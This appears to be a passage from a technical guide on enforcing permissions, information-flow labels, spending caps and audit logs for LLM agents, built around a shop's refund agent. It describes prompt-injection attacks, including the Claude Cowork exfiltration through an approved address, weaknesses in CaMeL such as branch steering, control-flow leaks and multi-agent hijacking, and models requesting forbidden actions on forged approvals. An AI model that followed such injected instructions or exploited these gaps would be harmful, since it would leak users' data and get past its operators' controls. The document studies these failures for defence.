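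Restoring an agent from a saved state can also increase its authority. Last week's snapshot, for example, may include a permission that the shop has since withdrawn. Agent libOS keeps only the restored permissions that are currently valid.

Agents can also gain tools while they run, either by loading a skill, which is a package of instructions and tools, or by writing tools themselves. Zhang requires that growth in Aₚ, the set of actions the model can see and request, never by itself increase the process's authority over existing resources. If the refund agent loads a skill with a "refund everything" tool, the model has a new action to request, but each payment still needs a capability and passes through the same gate. A tool written by the model runs in a restricted environment whose only exit leads to the same checks. Authority can still grow if an operator deliberately grants more, and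 a process can receive rights over something it has just created.

Hiding a tool from the model doesn't reduce the model's authority either. If the shop deletes the refund tool from the model's instructions but leaves the capability in place, any other route to the refund operation still works.

### Where data may go

An email to a customer can be a permitted operation and still contain another customer's address. To prevent this, the controller can attach labels to data and check them against each recipient. The labels in Agent libOS record how sensitive the data is, whom it belongs to, and how far the system can trust its source and its integrity. When a process combines data, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust and integrity of its parts. In simplified form, Agent libOS lets a request r deliver data with labels ℓ to a recipient s if

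(cleared(s, ℓ) or released once) and integrity(ℓ) ≥ minimum for r.

The operator keeps the list of recipients and their clearances, so the model can't declare a web address trustworthy. An operation with several recipients must declare all of them. A release is a person's permission to send one exact piece of data to one recipient, within the limits set for that recipient, and it expires once used. It never waives the integrity condition, because permission to share a statement isn't evidence that it's true. The shop could use the integrity condition to require that refund amounts come from its price table, never from a complaint.

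These labels can become too broad to be useful. Once the model has read two customers' records, everything it writes carries both customers' labels, even a sentence that draws on neither. The email to the first customer then fails the check. More precise labels require a design in which no single model reads everything.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is such a design (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the agent will read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model never reads the data that tools return. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values from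 it, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function uses these labels to allow or deny the call.

In the shop, the program might look up the order, have the quarantined model classify the fault, take the refund amount from a table, and pay it if the fault is on the approved list. A hidden instruction to refund nine other orders reaches only the quarantined model, whose answer fills one variable. The program has no call that refunds other orders, so the instruction can't trigger those refunds. The attacker can still make the quarantined model report a scratch as a crack, and so trigger a refund the program already provides for. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this remaining influence "branch steering".

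Separating the two models doesn't by itself protect the data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a machine-checked example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program, as planned, sends it. Adding labels and a monitor blocks the message whatever the quarantined model returns. A refusal can still leak something about the notes to an attacker who can read the refused request with its arguments, but not to one who sees only the name of the refused tool. The shop should therefore consider who can read its log of refusals.

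### CaMeL's test results

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. To test security, it pairs these tasks with an attacker's goals and hides the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Testers count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from the security company SentinelAI, gives CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Two later papers reran CaMeL to compare it with their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's data policies on and off, and its attack counts include only runs that finished.

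| Rerun | Data policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, full benchmark | Not stated | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

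The low attack counts are not all due to the data policies. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that in its own runs of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, much of the protection came from unfinished work. The model's programs usually fetched the data and stopped before the step the user wanted, so the attack failed along with the task. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the program for the ordinary task would never contain, so the separation of the two models generally stops it. Only the other 47 combinations really test the data policies.

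Even those 97 included an exception. One task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested. The program carried out the attacker's instructions even though the separation had kept them out of the model's input.

With the policies on, both models completed the same 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as before. Some of the tasks they no longer completed require what the policies forbid, such as paying a bill according to an outside file. Garby and colleagues' own agent lets its program endorse particular untrusted values for sensitive use before it has read any outside data. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs, and 2 of 432 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the attacker had replaced a file that the user wanted the agent to use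 for a payment.

Better models reduce some of the loss in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on an industrial benchmark after giving each agent in a multi-agent system its own CaMeL. It averaged 21.6 percentage points over five models and 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they set no data policies. A stronger model can write better programs, but no program can complete a task that needs a data flow the policy forbids.

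CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, using a version of GPT-4o. At that rate, the shop's $10 would cover just over a third as many cases.

### Where the separation breaks down

Labels protect only against the information flows that the interpreter tracks. Garby and colleagues describe a gap in how CaMeL handles branches. When the program changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter marks the variable as secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals the result of the test on the secret. An ordinary loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs can also leak a secret. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal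 one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Tallam and Miller list similar leaks through running times, error messages and the number of times a loop repeats.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request can be trusted. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with a harmful step among routine ones. The model carried out the harmful step in 24 of 25 runs. Separating trusted from untrusted text does not stop this attack, because the harmful instruction arrives as trusted text. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data would stop such an attack.

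Combining several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator had one agent fetch data and gave a summary to another agent to send. CaMeL protected all three. The coordinator placed the summary inside its instruction to the sending agent, which treated the whole instruction as its user's request. The sending agent therefore trusted text that had been planted in the database, and also sent the data to an outsider. They show that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool can fail in this way. Narrowing the sending agent's permissions, as attenuation requires, would have limited the harm but not prevented the hijacking.

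As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues give each call between agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without either defence, which they say may be because the benchmark's attacks are weak. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how much security CaMeL adds for the newest models.

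For some tasks, the separation can't work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks where the untrusted data itself sets out the steps to take. If a supplier's web page explains how to return a faulty product, the privileged model can't plan the return without reading the page.

Software can check a whole program before it runs, which isn't possible when the model issues requests one at a time. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't express the rule that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite model of its possible paths and check such rules on all of them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the path as feedback and can revise the program. The check treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe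 program. It can confirm that every path includes a call to close the ticket, but not that the call will succeed.

### Permissions that grant more than intended

A gate can apply its rule correctly and still let through what its designers wanted to stop. Anthropic reports an example in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that could contact only approved internet addresses. These included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's files to a stranger's account on that service. The software that enforced the list let the files out because the destination was an approved address.

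Anthropic had treated the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It later recommended treating each entry as a grant of a capability, because approving an address makes every function behind it available. The company now allows requests to its service only if they carry the credential issued for the current session, which blocks requests that use other people's accounts.

The refund agent needs to reach a payment service, but the same address may also accept transfers to new recipients, changes to bank details and exports of customer data. Approving the address approves all of these. For each approved address, the designer should list the functions it offers and the accounts they can act on, then restrict both. The list needs review whenever the provider adds a function, because that expands the permission the shop has granted without any change to the shop's rules.

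In Anthropic's case, the established isolation software worked, but the company's own address filter failed. Anthropic also describes bugs in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user was asked whether to trust the project. Complete mediation therefore has to begin when the program starts. A company that writes its own gate should expect most of the faults to be in that new code and in the startup order.

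### Valid signatures on false claims

Suppose the shop pays some refunds only after the warehouse confirms the product's return. The gate can check the warehouse's digital signature on that confirmation. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a similar case, a $100 expense claim that needs signed approval. Their check passes if the signatures cover this exact claim and action, are recent enough, and come from a sufficient group of signers. The recency condition applies to the signatures, so a claim that was true when signed on Monday can still pass on Tuesday after the facts have changed.

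The check works well against missing or invalid approvals. When Zhu and colleagues gave models claims with invalid proof, Nemotron 3 Super requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The gate carried out none of these requests, as its construction guarantees. But a dishonest or hijacked signer can produce a perfectly valid signature on a false claim. The smallest number of such signers needed to deceive the gate is

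κ = min |Q|,

where Q ranges over the groups of signers that may approve the action. One is enough if any single signer can approve, while a rule that requires two of three raises the number to two. In a test with Llama, no false claims led to the action when too few signers were compromised, and all of them did once the number reached κ. Zhu and colleagues had selected Llama partly for its behaviour in a pilot, so the test illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate how often models would act this way.

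Adding signers also doesn't help unless they are independent. If the shop's two signers share a login, someone who steals the password can sign as both. The calculation of κ assumes that honest signers never sign a false claim, but they can do so in good faith if both rely on the same forged photograph. Requiring more signatures may stop legitimate actions too. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action for only 0.8% of true claims. Where an independent record exists, the gate should check the fact directly, for example by looking up the returned parcel in the carrier's tracking data.

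### What remains for the model to choose

With the controls in place, the agent handling the cracked kettle can still refund $38, ask for a photograph or pass the case to staff. If its capability allows refunds of "up to $38", it can also refund $20. The action it proposes, and the arguments it supplies, may differ between runs. A fixed table of amounts would determine only the size of the refund.

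The gate also cannot determine whether a permitted action is the right one. Suppose two customers send the same words and the same photograph, but one of them copied the photograph from the internet. If the controller has recorded nothing that distinguishes the cases, the gate receives the same request and relevant state for both. Because the gate is deterministic, it must return the same decision for both customers, which is wrong for one of them.

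## Capping what the system may spend

An agent whose capability covers one refund of at most $38 can still make a hundred model calls before requesting that refund. Only the $10 daily cap can stop those calls, and the controller can't know what a call costs until it ends. The controller can either add up costs as calls finish and stop further calls once the total reaches the cap, or reserve each call's maximum possible cost before it starts.

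### Counting afterwards and reserving beforehand

Suppose the provider charges $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. The agent sends 40,000 tokens of complaint, policy and order history, which cost $0.12. It caps the reply at 32,000 tokens, which would cost $0.48, so the call costs at most $0.60. A typical reply has 2,000 tokens and costs $0.03, so a typical call costs $0.15.

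Suppose the shop has spent $9.99 of its $10 daily limit when eight sessions try to make a call at once. A controller that adds each call's cost only after the call finishes sees $9.99 at every check and allows all eight. If every call reaches its $0.60 maximum, the day's total is 9.99 + 8 × 0.60 = $14.79.

In general, let B be the cap, n the largest number of calls that run at once, and m the maximum cost of one call. When the last call starts, the counter is below B and excludes only the costs of calls still running, of which there are at most n, including the new one. The final total is therefore below B + n·m. With one call at a time, the overshoot stays below $0.60.

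A controller that reserves keeps two numbers: S, the cost of finished calls, and R, the sum of the reservations for calls still running. It starts a call only if

S + R + m ≤ B

and adds m to R in the same step. When the call ends with an actual cost of c, the controller subtracts m from R and adds c to S, which is the settlement. Starting a call keeps S + R within B because of the test, and settling can't raise the sum because c ≤ m. Real spending is never more than S + R, so it never passes $10. At $9.99, the test gives $10.59 for each of the eight calls, and the controller refuses them all.

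As with the refund count, the test and the addition must happen as one indivisible step. Suppose spending stands at $9.40 with no calls running, and only one more $0.60 call fits under the cap. If eight sessions run the test before any of them adds its $0.60, all eight pass and the total can reach $14.20. Zhang's Agent libOS distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects an operation that can't fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which the runtime stores before it sends the request. A preflight check is useful for rejecting requests early, but it can't enforce the cap when calls run in parallel.

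The shop could also keep the simpler counter and set its cutoff lower, at $10 − $4.80 = $5.20. Spending would then stay below $10, but since calls average $0.15, most days would end with more than a third of the budget unused.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compares five existing ways of limiting an agent with a library that reserves part of the budget before each call. Three of the five limit the number of steps or turns, and two track cost but check it only after the call. With a cap of $0.02, all five overspent in 30 of 30 runs, while the library never did. Khan ran these tests at a temperature of zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one demonstration. The library also stayed within its cap in 160 further runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.

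### The price of reserving

Each reservation holds $0.60 for a call that costs $0.15 on average. If calls run one at a time and each costs exactly $0.15, the shop can make 63 calls and spend $9.45 before the remainder is too small for another reservation. If the costs were known in advance, the shop could make 66 calls and spend $9.90.

Reservations limit parallel calls more than sequential ones. Eight parallel calls reserve $4.80, although they will probably spend about $1.20. Once S passes $5.20, fewer than eight can run at once, and above $8.80 only one can. If S + m > B, no call of this size can run again today, and the controller should send the case to staff. If S + m ≤ B and only the open reservations block the call, it can wait for them to settle.

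The unused share of the budget grows when the cap is small compared with the cost of one call. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave it 40 tasks with a cap of $0.05. The library served 22, refused 18 and spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. If the cap is below the maximum cost of a single call, the controller refuses everything.

The easiest remedy is a lower output limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the shop's maximum cost per call falls from $0.60 to $0.18, and eight parallel calls reserve only $1.44. The limit must still leave room for a complete reply, because a refund request that is cut off in the middle is useless. TokenOps, a cost controller that Microsoft describes in an engineering post, lowers the limit only if the next call's maximum cost exceeds the remaining budget. In that case, it may stop the run instead.

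A better estimate of the input also brings the reserved amount closer to the actual cost. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the text's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserves 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A version that adjusts to earlier calls lowers the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens with the provider's tokenizer lowers the ratio to about 1.0 to 1.1 but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The ratio is that low only when the unused part of the output allowance costs little, because counting the input tokens doesn't predict the length of the output.

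### The cap theorem and what it assumes

Khan states the guarantee as a theorem about an abstract ledger. Let B₀ be the initial budget, cᵢ the amount the provider bills for call i, and rᵢ the amount reserved for it. Then at every point in the run

Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B₀.

If the controller returns unused money to the budget, rᵢ has to mean the amount still held or charged for call i afterward. Otherwise the second inequality would fail for the shop, whose 63 calls reserve a total of $37.80 on a day when it spends $9.45.

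The theorem holds for every model output, but it needs five assumptions, and four of them concern the provider.

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The estimated number of input tokens is at least the number the provider bills | The provider counts tokens differently, or adds text of its own to the request |
| The provider bills no more output tokens than the limit allows | The model produces reasoning tokens that the limit doesn't cover |
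| The charge used for settlement is at least the real charge | The usage report is missing or too low |
| Prices stay the same during the session | The provider raises a price and the controller's price list is out of date |
| The budget is small enough for the program's number format | A configuration error |

The first assumption has to be checked by measurement. The worst undercount Khan observed for Anthropic's models was a factor of 1.88, on requests with nested tool descriptions, so the library doubles its estimate for those models. A Python simulation that used the same procedure and arithmetic but a coarser estimate reserved too little and overspent with two of three providers.

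Hidden reasoning can break the second assumption. Some models produce reasoning text before the reply, and the provider bills for it without returning it. Khan puts its volume at 5 to 50 times that of the visible reply and treats it as outside the output limit. Suppose the shop reserves $0.18 for a call with a 4,000-token limit, and the model writes 2,000 visible and 40,000 hidden tokens. The call then costs $0.12 for input, $0.03 for the visible reply and $0.60 for hidden reasoning. The total is $0.75, more than four times the reservation. Several providers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens, which the controller can set, adding their maximum cost to the reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents at the shop's prices. If a provider's output limit already counts reasoning tokens, the assumption holds, so the shop needs to find out what its limit covers.

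The third assumption matters because settlement returns money based on the provider's usage report. Khan simulated providers that underreported, using 1,000 real pairs of reservation and cost. With truthful reports, none of 1,000 simulated sessions exceeded the cap. When the reports showed half the real cost, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the average excess across all sessions was 13.9%. When they showed a fifth of the real cost, every session exceeded the cap, and the average excess was 138%. Correcting the ledger against the actual bill after every three calls reduced that excess to 23%. The ledger alone can't reveal underreporting because it contains only the reported amounts.

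The shop could avoid relying on usage reports by never returning unused money to the budget. Each call would then use up its full $0.60, and $10 would pay for 16 calls instead of 63. A spending limit set in the provider's system is a useful second barrier, since no fault in the shop's code can bypass it. But such limits usually cover a whole account, so they can't keep one agent or case within its share.

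### Reported overruns

Khan collected 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which users of agent frameworks reported unexpected costs. In the largest, one user lost about $2,150. In another, a coding agent got stuck in a loop while summarising its own history and cost its user $235 in four days. *Agent Contracts* repeats a report of two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification for eleven days.

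Khan's incidents are good evidence that overspending recurs in independently written software, but they can't show what share of agents overspend, because of how Khan selected them. The 21 projects came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Each had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a reported issue whose title mentioned cost overruns. Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps acknowledged by maintainers, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

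Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without searching for budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified that sample. In the main catalogue, the causes are less certain than the overruns. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and delegation to parallel agents accounts for 11. A second person who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

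### One budget for several agents

Agents with separate counters can overrun a budget in the same way that the refund limit can be overrun. Microsoft found this in a test system where a research agent passed its findings to a second agent to summarise. The run had a $2 cap, but each agent ran in its own process and started its own counter at zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. Microsoft replaced the two counters with one shared ledger.

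A shared ledger is enough when the agents take turns. When they run in parallel, each must also reserve its money in the ledger in one step. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared total just after the call. This is faster but leaves the copy briefly out of date, so the default can't enforce a hard cap on parallel agents.

Khan tested three sub-agents running in parallel on a shared budget of 0.06 cents. Each made one call that cost 0.023 cents, so the budget covered two calls but not three. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the counter before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. The other versions reserved 0.031 cents before each call, either from a shared counter protected by a lock or from a separate third of the budget.

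| Version | Cap | Calls allowed per run | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 0.06 cents | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 0.06 cents | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three | 0.06 cents | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three | 0.10 cents | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

These runs, again at a temperature of zero, show how the fault works but not how often it would occur. The lock covers only the reservation, so the calls can still run in parallel. Splitting the budget is safe without a lock, but it can leave money unusable. With a budget of 0.06 cents, no sub-agent's third was enough for a call, although the whole budget would have paid for one or two.

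Khan's library adds protection against programming mistakes because the Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after splitting it. A correctly locked counter keeps spending within the cap just as well, but programmers have to remember the lock. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimate matched the library.

*Agent Contracts* states the general rule for splitting. If an agent with budget B gives its sub-agents the budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

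Σ bⱼ ≤ B.

The sum must also include the parent's own spending. The share an agent keeps for its own spending, plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents, must not exceed its budget, and the agent must not spend more than that share. An agent without sub-agents then stays within its budget. If each sub-agent's team stays within that sub-agent's budget, the parent's team stays within the parent's budget, because the team spends at most the parent's own spending plus the sum of the bⱼ. Applying this step from the lowest level upwards shows that the limit holds for a hierarchy of any depth.

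The argument fails if a single agent can exceed its budget, and *Agent Contracts* reports such a case. In 50 trials, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked on a topic under a joint limit of 100,000 tokens. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. *Agent Contracts* still counts "zero conservation violations" across the 50 trials, because the phrase means only that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the parent's. That doesn't by itself limit the total used. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the team would have reached 116,000.

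The monitor in *Agent Contracts* adds up tokens after each action, so a single expensive call can exceed the budget. *Agent Contracts* describes this as a basic limitation. However, if the controller sets an output limit, the call's maximum cost is known in advance. Khan ran the framework's budget types with a check before each call and a cap of $0.02, and saw no overspending.

Fixed shares of a budget waste money when one agent needs less than expected and another needs more. *Agent Contracts* recommends holding back 10% to 15% of the budget and returning finished agents' unused money to a common pool. The controller should return an agent's unused money only after all its calls have settled, or it may allocate the same money twice.

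### Refunds, deadlines and actions that can't be undone

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, the computation it uses, from the money, time and stock its actions commit. Tokens belong to the internal budget. The same procedure works for refunds, and more easily, because a $38 refund can cost at most $38. The controller reserves one of the day's 20 refunds before it contacts the payment service, so two simultaneous requests can't both claim the last one.

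An action may draw on several budgets at once. If the shop adds a daily cap of $600 on refunds, a request needs both a place in the count and $38 of the total. For every resource k, the controller checks

Sₖ + Rₖ + mₖ ≤ Bₖ

and reserves all of the resources or none. If refunds and store credit have separate totals, an agent that has used up one can continue with the other, so the shop should let both draw on the same total.

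*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with two budgets, one for tool calls and one for output tokens. The controller estimates how much of each budget every possible next step would use, picks the step with the best expected value relative to that estimate, and deducts the actual use afterwards. An estimate of typical use is suitable for ranking steps in this way, but a guaranteed cap has to be based on the maximum a step could use.

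Time is different because it passes even when no call is running. *Agent Contracts* compares the elapsed time with the limit before each action, so an action that starts just in time can end too late. The equivalent of a reservation is to start a step only if its maximum duration fits in the time left. If the shop hands over open cases after 23 hours and stops waiting for a model call after two minutes, it should start no call later than 22 hours and 58 minutes into the case, and the controller must enforce the two-minute limit itself.

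Average durations are a poor guide for setting time limits. In *Agent Contracts*, a model solving logic puzzles with a 30-second limit ran out of time on 26% of attempts, although the reported average was 6.9 seconds. The provider may also finish a reply and bill for it after the system has stopped waiting.

When an action can't be undone, the shop has to decide what its limit is for. Suppose a member of staff notices a wrong refund and the customer agrees to return the money. Zhang treats such a compensating step as a new operation that needs its own authority and record. The shop must decide separately whether the original refund still counts towards its limit of 20. If the limit exists to contain the day's mistakes, the refund should still count. A shop can also assign risk points to each action and cap the total, but this limits estimated risk, and the estimates may be wrong.

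### When the outcome is unknown

Settlement requires the actual cost, which the controller may never receive if the connection breaks, the provider doesn't respond, or the controller crashes during a call. Agent libOS sorts these cases by what the runtime can prove.

If the runtime stored a reservation but can show that the request was never sent, it releases the reservation in full. If the request may have been sent, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown and charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. A timeout or missing response never counts as proof that nothing happened. The reservation must be in permanent storage before the request is sent, because a crash would erase a reservation held only in memory, and the restarted controller could then spend the same money again.

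The shop counts $0.60 against its budget for a model call that times out, even if the provider later bills $0.15 or nothing. Five timeouts would use up $3 of the day's $10, though their real cost may be under a dollar. Overcounting won't push real spending past the cap, but it can end the agent's working day early. Cancelled replies call for the same treatment. Khan notes that when a program stops receiving a reply halfway, the final usage report may never arrive, so the last figure the program received can be too low.

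If the outcome of a refund is unknown, the controller doesn't resend the request, and it keeps both the refund's place in the count and the $38 reserved. If the payment service supports it, the controller can look up the refund's status, for example with a reference number it attached to the original request. Once the service confirms whether it paid, the controller makes the charge final if it did or releases both reservations if it didn't. Until then, the shop's record has to show the refund as unresolved.

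A call that runs past midnight can also push the new day over its cap. This can happen if the controller clears all reservations when the day changes and later charges the call to the new day, where no reservation covers it. The controller can avoid this by charging each call to the day on which it made the reservation, although the provider's bill may show the call under the next date.

### Telling the model its budget

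The controls described so far work without telling the model its budget. Many systems also tell it how much remains so that it can plan its spending. *Agent Contracts* calls this soft enforcement and cites earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions. Stating the budget in the prompt therefore can't replace the cap, but it may lead the model to spend less than the cap allows.

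The framework's largest reported saving probably comes from this effect. The test used 70 programming problems, and in each, one agent wrote code and another tested it. In one condition, the agents had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much remained. In the other, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no information about resources.

| | With limits and budget information | Without |
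|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% (37 of 70) | 60.0% (42 of 70) |

The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens. The difference in success wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The token limit can't explain the saving, because no limited run reached it. A single run at 50,000 tokens would have made the variance about three times the reported value. The saving must come from the limit on rounds, the information in the prompts or both, and their effects can't be separated with this test design.

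To plan within a budget, an agent also has to estimate what it still needs. Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each model working on a task, then replayed the record and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or indicate that it could no longer finish.

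In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. In the warehouse task, the best model's ranges contained the true remaining cost about half the time, and most models did worse. After 60% of the budget was gone, models still predicted success in more than 70% of cases where the run eventually failed. Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at estimating. For total cost in the warehouse task, projecting from the average spending so far was often as accurate as the model's estimate, and a controller can do that calculation without a model.

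Training helps with some tasks. On the box puzzles, a small model's ranges contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. On the warehouse task, the trained model reached 78.5%. But models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so a shop would have to train on its own cases.

Even poor estimates can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the controller stopped a run the first time the model labelled it impossible, this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The refund agent could pass the case to staff at that point, so a false alarm would take up some staff time but the customer would still get an answer.

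TokenOps intervenes without requiring an estimate from the model. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and adds an instruction to answer with the information already gathered. In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, this rule and others in TokenOps lowered the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished under the cap from 18 to 26. An uncontrolled run that finished above the cap counts as a failure in this measure, so the increase doesn't show that the answers got better.

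### What the cap leaves to chance

Suppose the shop allows $2 for each case and an attempt to resolve one costs $0.50. The agent gets four attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the agent resolves the case is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

The system resolves 76% of cases without staff when p = 0.3 and 48% when p = 0.15. Spending stays within $2 in both situations, so the controller's worst-case guarantee still holds if a new model or a new kind of complaint halves p. But the share of cases that go to staff rises from 24% to 52%.

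Each increase in the cap raises the chance of success by less than the one before. With $4 per case, the chance for p = 0.15 rises to 73%. To reach 95%, the shop would have to allow 19 attempts, or $9.50, almost the whole day's budget for a single case. The cap determines how much the shop risks on a case that may never succeed, but it doesn't change the average cost per resolved case, which is $0.50 / p, or $1.67 for p = 0.3 and $3.33 for p = 0.15.

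Assuming that attempts are independent is usually too optimistic, because an agent that fails a case once is likely to fail it again. Suppose the agent can't resolve half of the cases and resolves the other half with probability 0.6 per attempt. The first attempt still succeeds in 30% of cases, but after four attempts the agent has resolved only 49% of cases instead of 76%, and nearly all the unresolved ones have used their full $2. A shop that measures only the first attempt can't tell these two situations apart, so it should measure how often the second, third and fourth attempts succeed before it decides how many to pay for.

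## Recording decisions and choosing what to audit

The shop needs to record every attempt so that it can measure how often a second or third attempt succeeds, and investigate refusals that customers dispute and payments that nobody can explain. The controller can guarantee that no payment goes out without a record, whatever the model outputs, if it writes the record before sending the payment.

### Writing the intent before the action

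If the controller pays first and writes afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment without a record. If it writes first, the same crash leaves a record without a known payment, which the restarted controller can find and investigate. For each proposal, the controller therefore follows these steps:

1. The gate decides on the request.
2. The controller writes the decision and its inputs to permanent storage. If the gate has allowed the request, this entry is the intent record.
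3. If the write fails, the controller refuses the request.
4. The controller sends the payment.
5. It adds an outcome record with the result "paid", "failed" or "unknown".

A refused request ends after step 2. If the storage fails at that moment, the shop loses the record of the refusal, but no money moves. The controller should then stop accepting proposals until it can write again.

Zhang's Agent libOS stores the intent, the budget reservation and the use of the capability in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave one of them without the others. If the controller restarts and finds an intent with no recorded outcome, it records the outcome as "unknown" unless it can show that it never sent the request.

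With this order of steps, the shop always has an intent record for every payment that passes through the gate, which is a safety property. It is a liveness property that every intent eventually gets a definite outcome, and this depends on the payment service's responses.

In Zhang's design, a record never counts as permission. If the log shows that a manager approved a $38 refund yesterday, the gate still needs a valid capability to pay it today. Otherwise anyone who could write to the log could authorise payments.

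### What a record must contain

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what compliance guides call for in a log entry: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data the agent read, the operation, the result of the policy check and a timestamp. Under these guides, the system should also write the entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it when the job ends. Such an entry shows who did what, but nobody can rerun the gate from it because it lacks the state and the policy version.

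Many agents' logs contain even less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to check existing logs against rules that depend on a run's history. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the check could do little more than flag risky types of action.

To rerun a decision, the shop needs every input of the gate's function g. The intent record for the cracked kettle could look like this:

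| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4127 |
| Time given to the gate | 2026-10-05, 14:02:11.000 UTC |
| Request in standard form | Refund; order 50173; 3,800 cents; USD; to the original card |
| State | 6 refunds allowed today; 0 cents refunded on this order so far |
| Capability | One refund on order 50173, at most 3,800 cents, unused |
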